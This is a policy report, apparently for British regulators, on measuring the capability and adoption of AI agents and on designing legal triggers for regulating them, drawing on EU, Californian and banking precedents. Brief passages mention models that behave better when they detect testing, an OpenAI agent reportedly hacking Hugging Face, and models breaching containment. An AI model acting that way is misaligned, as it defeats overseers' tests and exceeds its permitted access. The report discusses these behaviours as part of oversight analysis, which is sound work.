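The comparison is weaker evidence against METR's measurements than the headline suggests, because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from Epoch's index, not a METR measurement. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam acknowledges. But even the lower estimate of seven hours is about 35 times OpenAI's figure, so it would be unwise to assume that an agent with a long time horizon on METR's tasks can do a day of ordinary work unsupervised.

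**People often don't use the best model.** METR concentrates on leading models and can't test them all. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the recent models it listed without a time horizon. GO-Science expects slightly weaker models to play a growing role because they are widely deployed. The spread of scores on ORGWorld suggests that these models can be far less reliable. A regulator that tracked only the leading models would overestimate what ordinary agents can do and might underestimate how often they go wrong. The maker of an agent also decides which tools and permissions it gets, so the regulator should test finished products as well as models.

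Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, tests of today's leading models give about half a year's warning of what criminals could run on their own computers, where no company could cut off their access.

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so good results in tests of conduct are weaker evidence than they appear.

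Since every measure has serious faults, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to compare several and to update them more than once a year. The table compares four published measures.

| Indicator | What it shows | How often it is updated | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of software task that a model completes half the time | Irregularly: in 12 of the 15 months to May 2026, with longer tasks added in November | METR, a nonprofit |
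| Epoch Capabilities Index | A model's overall rank across many tests | As leading models come out | Epoch AI, a research organisation |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Share of an employer's requirements that a model's work meets | October and November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up the development of AI | Once, in autumn 2026 | METR, with redactions by Anthropic |

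## Measuring how widely agents are used and how much they are trusted with

Alongside an agent's failure rate, a regulator needs figures on its adoption, which can mean any of the following:

- **Access:** how many people or firms have an agent, for example because they set up an account.
- **Regular use:** how many of them use it in a typical week.
- **Delegation:** how many tasks they give it.
- **Authority:** what they allow it to do. Letting an agent read email takes less trust than letting it send messages, pay for things or act without approval.

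These can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example of a shopping agent:

| Measure | At launch | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10 million | 11 million | Up 10% |
| Weekly users | 4 million | 3 million | Down 25% |
| Tasks per week | 8 million | 30 million | Up 275% |
| Users who let it pay without approval | 100,000 | 600,000 | Up 500% |

The company would probably advertise the number of accounts, while a newspaper could truthfully report that the agent was losing regular users. But the people who stayed now give it ten tasks a week instead of two, and far more of them have stopped checking its purchases. If it acts improperly in 1% of tasks, improper actions have risen from 80,000 a week to 300,000.

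### What business surveys count

Recent estimates of AI use in Britain include 32%, 35%, 55% and 71%, depending on who ran the survey and who was surveyed. The lowest comes from *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), a telephone survey of 3,503 businesses conducted between January and April 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI had doubled from 16% a year earlier. ONS, Britain's official statistics office, found in June that 35% of firms with ten or more staff used at least one AI technology. When it asked workers, 55% said they used AI for work or education.

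The 71% figure is the British result from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of senior executives in four countries. The ONS suggests executives give higher figures because they count any AI anywhere in the firm. Workers may also use AI that their employer has not officially adopted, which would explain why a larger share of workers than of firms report using it.

These figures give little information about how much anyone uses AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In the ONS survey, the share of firms using AI has almost tripled since late 2023, but only 10% of those firms say they use it extensively. Large firms were especially likely to be unsure how much they used it.

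None of these figures counts agents. The ONS categories include language models and image processing but not agents, so a firm whose agent pays invoices could give the same answer as one whose staff use a chatbot to edit emails.

*AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the government's science and technology department (DSIT), reports that 7% of the firms using AI in early 2025 used agents, or about one in 90 of all firms. This estimate comes from the first wave of a telephone survey and rests on roughly 45 firms. The interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology, so they could have missed staff who used agents without permission. The figure is useful mainly as a baseline for later waves.

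The consultancy McKinsey got much higher numbers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. "Scaling" could describe agents in one department or throughout a company, so the rise among large organisations is more informative than the level.

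The US Census Bureau's figures on business use of AI are hard to compare over time because the survey question changed. Until October 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*. In November it began asking about use in any business function. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) reports that the old rate had stayed between 3% and 9% for two and a half years. The new rate was 17% to 20% between December and May, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A regulator that planned to act when the rate reached 15% might therefore have acted because of the change in wording.

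Counting firms rather than workers changes the estimate almost as much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a supplement to the same survey, reports that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by their number of workers.

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. In early 2025 about 9% did, and by the end of June actual use was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Over 20% expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, slightly more than the 17% to 20% who were using it by early May. Two forecasts are a short track record, but a similar question about agents would give regulators some warning at little cost. The survey already samples about 1.2 million businesses and asks each one once every 12 weeks, according to the National Academies.

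| Source | What it counts | Latest figure | Agents or any AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, businesses | British firms with at least ten staff | 35%, June 2026 | Any AI |
| ONS, workers | People using AI for work or education | 55%, May–June 2026 | Any AI |
| DSIT, first wave | British firms using AI, and the share of those using agents | 16% and 7%, early 2025 | Both, separately |
| U.S. Census Bureau | American firms using AI in any business function | 17–20%, December 2025–May 2026 | Any AI |
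| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents from large organisations "scaling" agents | 40%, August 2026 | Agents |
| Meta | People who set up its Muse agent in the US and Canada | Over 10 million, October 2026 | One agent |

### Why platform launches break smooth forecasts

The Muse figure is about one agent, so it is more relevant than a survey about AI in general. But it measures only access, and Meta's chief executive had a commercial reason to announce it.

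Muse's rapid spread still matters for planning. A regulator who had seen a million people using agents, with the number doubling every six months, would have expected 10 million after about 20 months. Muse took six weeks, because Meta could offer it to people who already used its other products.

The earlier formula for setting a threshold assumes steady doubling, so it fails here. The day before launch, Muse had no public users, and no rate of doubling turns zero into 10 million. For an agent launched on an existing platform, a better estimate is:

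new accounts = people on the platform × share offered the agent × share who accept

If a platform has 40 million British users, offers an agent to half of them, and 10% of those accept, it gains 2 million agent accounts. When the company later offers the agent to everyone, the total could double to 4 million within days. A regulator cannot predict that jump from earlier use, but the company knows when it plans to make the offer.

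Muse's North American launch provides a rough forecast for Britain. Its ten million accounts there equal about 2.6% of the population of the United States and Canada. The same share in Britain would be around 1.8 million accounts by early January 2027, six weeks after the British launch. If the actual number is very different, the regulator will learn how far it can rely on foreign launches to forecast British uptake.

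### What developers' usage studies add

Developers can see what people do with their products, and some publish summaries. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compares several of these summaries. In November 2025, computing and mathematical work made up 36% of the use of Anthropic's chatbot and 52% of the use of its API, through which other companies build Anthropic's models into their own software, including agents. The share was 30% of queries for Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, which can book flights.

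The Comet figures measure use of an agent, the chatbot figures do not, and the API figures mix agents with other software. A study of OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, comes closer to separating agents from other software. It found that by late 2025, about 15% of the text that models processed there involved agents calling tools.

All of these figures are shares of one company's business, measured in units as different as conversations and fragments of text. They suggest that programmers were among the first heavy users of agents. A regulator can't use them to work out how many purchases British consumers delegated last month, because a share of 30% could represent a thousand tasks or a billion.

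There is less evidence on how much authority agents are given. Stein cites a survey of people who build and deploy agents, in which 68% typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened. In DSIT's survey, 67% of firms using AI said that people checked its output significantly, and only 2% said that nobody checked it. That question covered all AI, not just agents, and firms may overstate their checks. The answers also predate Muse and Dots, which ordinary people use without an employer setting limits.

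### The study of tool servers

Another way to measure authority is to look at the tools agents can use. Many developers publish tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that gives an AI model one or more tools for tasks such as reading a bank balance or sending a payment.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gathered 27,899 public listings for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and found over 1,000 servers related to finance. It used a language model and human reviewers to sort these servers into five levels of autonomy, based on what each let a model do. Servers at the top two levels can carry out actions such as transferring assets, not just read and analyse data. Their share of newly published servers grew between December 2024 and July 2025, most sharply in the last month.

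That was a useful early sign, but it measured the authority developers offer, which users may never grant. AISI did not check whether the servers did what their publishers claimed, and anyone can publish a payment tool, even if nobody installs it.

Stein's March 2026 study also counts downloads. It covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers and divides them into tools that read data, tools that reason about it, and tools that act, for example by editing a file or sending money. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

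A separate scale for payments has five steps: no payment function, viewing payment records, creating a payment request, paying through a service such as PayPal, and paying directly, for instance in cryptocurrency. The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold, while the total number of tools grew 36-fold over the same period. Comparing servers with tools is inexact, but payments seem to have grown roughly in line with everything else. Coding agents helped to create 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026, so the growth in tools may partly reflect that they have become easier to make. Business, finance and customer service account for 18% of published tools, but servers for that work get only 5% of downloads.

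The shift towards action tools is better evidence, because overall growth does not affect a percentage in the same way. Even so, downloads do not measure how often agents act. A programmer who installs the same server on ten machines may count ten times, and someone who connects a calendar inside ChatGPT may not count at all. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download records and warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The figures by country stopped in October 2025, so a British regulator could not use them to track agents in Britain.

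An agent with a browser tool can pay on almost any website without a payment tool, so counting payment servers also misses these payments. General-purpose tools of this kind rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. If that rise continues, the count will miss a growing share of agents' payments.

The method's main advantage is that it can give early warning. Someone published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. That is only one example, but the data is public, and the payments work was part of a trial with Britain's financial authorities.

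Two security vendors have published larger counts since then. PolicyLayer's *The State of MCP Security* (2026) covers 32,820 servers as of July, 43% of which offer a tool that can destroy data or run commands. According to *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026), Island reported in August that 49% of 33,563 server builds had possible security problems. Both counts measure what tools could do, and security vendors have a reason to make the results sound alarming.

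PolicyLayer also calculates that an agent with five servers has a 94% chance of having at least one such dangerous tool:

1 − (1 − 0.43)⁵ ≈ 0.94

The calculation assumes the user picked the five servers at random, which nobody does. Its underlying point is still sound, because people grant authority one connection at a time and may not notice how much their agent has accumulated.

### Complaints, incidents, payments and web traffic

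Complaints are a poor measure of use because they also depend on how often agents fail and how willing people are to complain. A fall in complaints could mean that agents have improved, that fewer people use them, or that customers have given up on getting an answer. Regulators can make complaints more useful by asking on their complaint forms whether an AI agent took part in the transaction, although some people won't know.

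Incident reports have a similar problem. Twenty incidents would be worrying among 100,000 users but much less so among 100 million, so a regulator also needs the number of users. The incident count also depends on what companies disclose. An official Australian tally would have missed the Medicare breach for three months.

Spending data is available quickly and doesn't rely on people's memories. In January 2026 Ramp, which sells corporate cards, found that 46.6% of businesses in its data were paying for AI, well over twice the official American rate. Cawley (2026) reports in *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic* that British small firms' spending on AI tools has also reached a new high. But spending data covers purchases of any AI, not just agents, and card companies' customers may not be typical. Spending data also misses free products, including Muse. According to ONS, free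 software is among the most common ways that British manufacturers, retailers and hotels adopt AI.

Records of what agents buy would be much more useful to a financial regulator, since they would show both what people delegate to agents and how much authority they give them. But when an agent uses its owner's saved card in a browser, the purchase may look ordinary to the bank. Researchers have proposed identifiers for agents, which would help if developers, shops and banks all used them.

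Websites have the same difficulty recognising agents, and blocking agents gives their operators a reason to disguise them. Web traffic can also overstate use. An agent that checks fifty shops before buying one kettle generates fifty visits, while a person might have looked at three. Traffic is therefore better for spotting a sudden change than for estimating how many people use agents.

### What only firms know

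Companies that run agents hold most of the missing information. Meta's voluntary scheme with the ICO could be a place to try out regular reporting, but comparable figures would require a duty on every large provider. Each quarter, a regulator would need them to report, for Britain:

- accounts, weekly users, and the share of new users still active after a month;
- tasks attempted and completed, by type, such as messages, purchases and changes to files;
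- how many users let the agent read, write, pay, or act without approval;
- how often users accept or refuse its requests for approval, and how long they take to decide;
- the number and value of its payments, and how many users dispute;
- planned launches, including how many people will be offered the agent.

The time people take to approve a request would help test the FCA's concern that they will click through approvals as they do with cookie notices. If most people approve a £200 purchase within two seconds, they are probably not reading the details. The regulator could then treat approval as a weak safeguard, whatever the product's settings.

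The regulator would have to define each term. Otherwise one company might count a holiday booking as one task and another might count it as thirty. Companies also have reasons to report high numbers to investors and low ones to regulators, particularly where a law imposes duties above a certain number of users. Occasional audits would discourage misreporting.

Reporting totals would be enough for most purposes. A data protection regulator shouldn't need records of individual purchases to find out how many people let an agent shop for them. Totals would also cost less to prepare. Small developers could still reasonably be exempt until their agents handle large sums or sensitive data.

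### Indicators to collect each quarter

A regulator could start with the survey questions and public tool data, which need no new powers, and add the others as it gains access to company records.

| Indicator | Aspect of adoption | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults and firms using an agent, or expecting to within six months | Access and regular use | New questions in official surveys | People may not know whether a product is an agent |
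| Weekly users, and share still active after a month | Regular use | Providers | Adding up providers counts some people twice |
| Tasks completed, by type | Delegation | Providers | Tasks vary greatly in size and importance |
| Users who allow payments without approval, and the amount spent | Authority | Providers | Some people grant permission and never use it |
| Share of approval requests that users refuse | Authority | Providers | A low rate could mean a good agent or careless users |
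| Action tools' share of downloads | Authority on offer | Public software registries | Mostly reflects developers, and misses built-in connections |
| Disputed purchases per 100,000 agent transactions | Harm, relative to use | Banks and payment firms | Banks cannot yet identify many agent purchases |
| People due to be offered an agent in the next six months | Future access | Providers, in confidence | Companies change their plans |

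## Triggers already written into law

Several laws already contain triggers for AI models and online platforms, and bank regulators have used one for about a decade.

| Trigger | Indicator | Number | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Computation used to train a model | More than 10²⁵ operations | The developer must notify the European Commission and manage the model's risks |
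| California's SB 53 | Computation used to train a model, and the developer's revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations; over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | The developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Business users in the EU | At least 10,000 | The Commission may designate the model as a systemic risk |
| EU Digital Services Act | Average monthly users in the EU | At least 45 million | Stricter duties start four months after designation |
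| EU scientific panel | Experts' judgement | A majority of members | The Commission may investigate |
| Countercyclical capital buffer | Credit compared with its trend | 2 to 10 percentage points above trend | Banks hold up to 2.5% more capital |

### Training compute in Europe and California

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Lawmakers use the total, called *training compute*, as a stand-in for what the model can do, because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Developers plan it before training starts, so a regulator can know the figure before there is a model to test. A common approximation is:

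training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁵ operations, which is the EU's threshold.

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is classified as posing a systemic risk. Its developer then has to test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can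 still designate the model as a systemic risk.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission's evaluation unit then had 36 staff and that an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face days earlier. By November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about such incidents.

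Nobody outside a company can easily check how much compute it used. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. The request seems fair, because a trigger based on self-reported compute is easiest to avoid near the threshold, where a small change in what counts as training could determine whether the duties apply.

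California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning toward it. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

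Companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue test exempts small firms, but a new company could use investors' money to build a very powerful model long before it earns that much. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations has extra duties in the EU but not in California. The compute thresholds in both laws are better understood as ways to limit the rules to a small group of developers, since neither threshold marks a known jump in danger.

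### Why compute fits agents poorly

Much of an agent's ability is added after training ends, when training compute is already fixed. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop of planning and acting, is most of what turns the model into an agent.

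Running a model for longer also adds ability. Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten, and software can check the answer. If the agent makes 20 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The agent has gone from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, with no change in its training compute. The real gain would often be smaller because attempts are not independent. GPT-5, for instance, failed every attempt at about a third of METR's medium-length tasks.

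The compute needed for a given ability also falls as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it halves about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations two years later using an eighth as many, well below the EU's threshold.

The biggest problem for a regulator of agents may be that the training-compute threshold applies to the developer of the model. A firm that rents access to someone else's model, connects it to a payment service and sells it as a shopping agent has trained nothing, so the threshold does not apply to it. Training compute also does not distinguish an agent that only reads its user's calendar from one that empties the user's bank account, since both could run on the same model.

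Compute still works as an easy first filter for deciding which models to examine. From September 2024 to June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) coordinated experts to develop practical ways of deciding when a model might pose systemic risks. One of the six resulting reports covers compute thresholds, and others propose frameworks for categorising models.

### Business users and end users

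The AI Act also lets the Commission designate models for reasons other than compute, using the criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). These include how autonomous the model is, what tools it can use, how many registered end users it has, and whether it has a high impact on the EU market. The law presumes a high impact once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

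These criteria cover both capability and adoption, and they describe agents better than a compute figure does. They are not a trigger, however, because the Commission may weigh them but does not have to. Passing 10,000 business users settles only one criterion, and the annex sets no threshold for end users.

The figure of 10,000 is also very low. The EU has over 30 million businesses, so a model could pass it when about one in 3,000 had access. The figure counts access rather than use, and it doesn't measure what those businesses let the model do. A model behind a spelling checker and one behind an agent that pays invoices could both pass it with the same number of businesses.

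### The 45 million rule

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a much more developed trigger based on adoption. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the relevant article. It works in four steps:

1. Online platforms and search engines publish their average monthly number of EU users every six months.
2. If a service has 45 million or more, the Commission designates it as "very large". The Commission can also rely on other information, in which case the company gets ten working days to respond.
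3. Four months after the Commission notifies the company, stricter duties apply. The company must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.
4. The designation ends if the service stays below 45 million for a whole year.

The last step prevents a service from falling in and out of the rules' scope each time its user numbers dip. The threshold represents 10% of the EU's population, and the Commission adjusts it only if the population changes by at least 5%.

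*On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), the European Commission's review of the rule's first years, reports 25 designations, more than officials had predicted, and one that had ended. The shopping site Shein opened its EU marketplace to other sellers in June 2023 and reported 108 million users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later. The fashion retailer Zalando challenged its designation in court and lost.

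The Commission, judging its own work, concluded that the threshold was well calibrated. The designations show that the rule covers large services. But a threshold also rests on the assumption that services below it are harmless, and the designations don't show this for a service with 30 million users.

For agents, waiting until 10% of the population uses them would mean acting late. Even with its rapid launch in North America, Muse got only about a quarter of the way to that threshold in six weeks. An agent with that many users, some of whom let it spend money, could already do a lot of damage.

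### How the rule reached ChatGPT

OpenAI reports EU user numbers for ChatGPT's search feature, and they passed the threshold in 2025.

| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

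The two earliest figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

Euronews (2025) reported in October 2025 that the Commission had begun assessing whether to designate ChatGPT. In February 2026 the Commission hoped to finish by the end of March (Agence Europe, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*), but it was still assessing in late April, when *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the figure of 159 million. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, and the stricter duties apply by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

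The decision therefore came about ten months after the first figure above the threshold, compared with two for Shein, and the duties will apply after about fifteen. Nobody disputed the number, but the DSA's strictest duties cover only platforms and search engines, and ChatGPT writes answers where a traditional search engine lists links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the Commission should look at what the service does for its users and treat it as a search engine. The Commission eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

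The argument was not new. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that they had explored ways to designate ChatGPT three years earlier. The Commission could also have seen the threshold approaching. Users had almost quadrupled between the first two figures in the table, and the second figure was 8% below it. If the Commission had started its legal analysis when that figure came out in spring 2025, and still taken ten months, it could have designated ChatGPT about half a year sooner. The delay broke no rule, because the DSA sets deadlines for companies but not for the designation decision.

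The reporting interval made the problem worse. Between March and September 2025 the average doubled about every four months, but OpenAI only had to report it every six. The first reported figure above the threshold was already almost three times as high as the threshold. A trigger for a product that spreads this fast needs more frequent reports, or a lower number at which preparation begins.

The designation's reach is also unclear. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that it covers the search function, and that the ordinary chat function might fall under the risk assessment as a "related system". The question is harder for agents such as Dots, because buying a television is even less like searching the web than chatting is. The duties concern illegal content, elections, children, public security and users' wellbeing, and were not written for an agent that overspends. In its 2025 review, the Commission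 accepted that AI might require it to revisit the law's categories in its next evaluation, due by November 2027.

### Experts who can raise an alert

The AI Act's numerical thresholds will miss some dangers, so the Act also lets a scientific panel send the Commission a formal warning, called a *qualified alert*. The panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) adds that a simple majority of the panel must support it.

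The European Commission has recruited 60 experts, most of them academics, for renewable two-year terms. With all 60 seats filled, 31 members have to agree. That requirement protects companies from the fears of a few individuals, but it could be slow to meet in an emergency, especially since the members have other jobs.

An alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and, in the most serious cases, have it taken off the market, but the Commission does not have to do any of this or even reply. The EU's drug warning system is stricter because each institution must respond to the previous one by a fixed date.

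The panel's members were appointed in June 2026. On 9 October, more than ten weeks after the Hugging Face incident, they held a special meeting about models escaping human control. They then contributed questions to the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to say when their models had breached containment, whether this affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of the panel's work up to 23 November, mentions no qualified alert.

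So far the experts have had an effect through informal advice, which may well be quicker than a vote of 60 people. Asking companies for facts was a sensible start. But the Commission can quietly ignore informal advice, while a formal alert would leave a record that it had been warned.

### Who can change the number

The laws also differ in how officials can correct a threshold that may turn out to be wrong. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold "when necessary" to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, and lets it rewrite the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission can make these changes without a new law, though Parliament and the EU's governments can block them, normally within three months. In the text in force on 27 July 2026, two years after the Act took effect, the threshold was still the original 10²⁵.

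California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes, which the state legislature would then have to pass. The Commission can make changes itself but has no deadline. A regulator would want both the power to make changes and a deadline, because officials with many other duties are unlikely to reopen a settled number unless something makes them.

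The DSA's population rule is the least flexible of the three, but has the advantage that nobody can lobby to change it. The EU's population has grown by 2.7 million since 2020, far below the roughly 22 million that would trigger an adjustment. Tying a threshold to population works when the threshold represents a share of the public, but not when it represents danger, which can change while the population stays the same.

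### A mature trigger: the bank capital buffer

Bank regulators have more experience with this kind of rule. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks in many countries lent heavily and had too little capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Regulators responded with the *countercyclical capital buffer*, extra capital that banks build up while lending is growing fast and can use in a downturn.

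The rule comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards. Its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) starts from the *credit gap*:

credit gap = (lending to households and businesses ÷ GDP) − the long-run trend of that ratio

If lending is 166% of GDP and the trend is 160%, the gap is 6 percentage points. Below 2 points, the guide recommends no buffer. Above 10, it recommends 2.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. In between:

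buffer = 2.5% × (credit gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%.

The committee set the lower threshold at 2 points so that the gap would pass it at least two or three years before a crisis, because banks get up to a year to raise the extra capital. It tested the numbers against past banking crises, and nobody can yet run a similar test for AI agents. Cuts to the buffer take effect immediately because banks need the relief most once a crisis has begun.

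The formula is only a guide, and national officials can choose a different rate if they explain why. They have good reason to want that freedom, because early estimates of the credit gap are unreliable. In *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (2011), Edge and Meisenzahl compared the American gap as officials would have calculated it at the time with later estimates from fuller data. The corrections were often as large as the gap itself, mainly because new data changed the estimated trend. Officials who followed the formula automatically could have made banks raise capital when there was no credit boom.

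Britain shows how much can go wrong even when officials use their judgement. Its credit gap was negative in the late 2010s because lending before 2008 had pushed up the trend, so the formula recommended no buffer. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wanted one anyway:

- In March 2016 it announced a buffer of 0.5% for March 2017, then cancelled it in July after the Brexit referendum.
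- It tried again, and the buffer reached 1% in November 2018.
- In December 2019 it announced an increase to 2% for December 2020. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, it cut the rate to zero.
- The buffer finally reached 2% in July 2023.

A shock hit during the one-year notice period twice, and both times the planned increase never took effect. The rate officials chose in 2019 took effect three and a half years later.

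At the start of 2020, Norway and Sweden had buffers of 2.5%, but the rate was still zero in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States. Those four countries therefore had no buffer to release when the pandemic caused an unexpected crisis. This doesn't prove that their officials missed a warning, because the pandemic had nothing to do with a lending boom.

Many regulators have since stopped waiting for the signal and now require some buffer in normal times, a practice the Basel Committee supported in 2022. They made this significant change even though the rule had decades of data behind it and an indicator that official statisticians publish. Regulators of agents have much less data and fewer official indicators, which suggests that they should not let all their protections depend on a threshold.

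### Rules that were meant to be revised

A review clause is another way to correct a rule. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), McCray, Oye and Petersen informally searched American environmental, health and safety regulation for programmes that commit in advance to revising a rule as knowledge grows and also take steps to produce that knowledge. They found 32 programmes that seemed to have some such commitment, but only five practised planned adaptation.

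The share for regulation in general is probably lower than five out of 32, because the search looked for programmes that seemed likely to qualify rather than taking a random sample.

One of their main examples is the American limit on fine particles in the air. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent committee of scientists. After the agency set its first limit for very fine particles in 1997, Congress paid for a large research programme on their effects, and the agency used the results in later reviews. But the five-year requirement was not enough on its own. The previous particle standard dated from 1987, and the agency finished the review that led to the 1997 limit only after the American Lung Association sued and a court set a deadline.

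The DSA does fairly well by this standard because it has dated reviews, and companies' six-monthly reports provide some of the evidence for them. SB 53 also has a yearly review, which its incident reports should help inform. The AI Act's power to change the compute threshold looks more like the 27 programmes that did not qualify, since the Act sets no date for using it.

### The American bills

In the United States, members of Congress have proposed basing government action on evaluations of what a model can do. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government stop dangerous ones.

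Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government order limits on how quickly capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

Evaluations measure danger more directly than training compute does, and evaluators could test a model with the tools an agent would have. However, a legal threshold based on them would have every weakness of the tests. A correction like the one METR made to its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 could decide whether a company may sell its product, and the company's lawyers would examine every assumption behind it.

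Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed. At recent rates, the length of the tasks that agents can complete would grow more than tenfold before the evaluators started work.

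## Designing a trigger for AI agents

The EU's threshold of 45 million users has an indicator, a number and a list of duties, but no deadline for the Commission to act. ChatGPT was above the threshold for about ten months before the Commission decided. A regulator writing a trigger for agents can avoid such gaps by settling every part in advance, including the deadline.

### The eight parts

The example of disputed purchases from the start of the planning process shows what a complete trigger looks like. The numbers are invented.

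| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What to watch | Disputed purchases per 100,000 agent transactions |
| Data source | Who supplies the figure and who checks it | Banks and payment firms, with a yearly audit |
| Threshold | The value that matters | 40 |
| Measurement period | How long the value must last | Average over three months |
| Action | What happens next | Publish draft refund rules |
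| Responsible body | Who does it | The regulator's payments division |
| Deadline | By when | 90 days |
| Rule for standing down | When the action ends | Withdraw the rules if the rate stays below 30 for a year |

The measurement period matters because rates vary by chance. If agents make 200,000 purchases a month and the true rate is 40 per 100,000, customers will dispute about 80 purchases in an average month. Chance alone could produce anything from 62 to 98 disputes (two standard deviations either side), which is a rate of 31 to 49. Over three months the range narrows to about 35 to 45. A longer period therefore means fewer false alarms, but the regulator finds out later and has to count that delay in its response time.

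The duties should end at a lower rate than the one that triggers them. If both were set at 40, a rate that hovered around 40 would keep switching the duties on and off.

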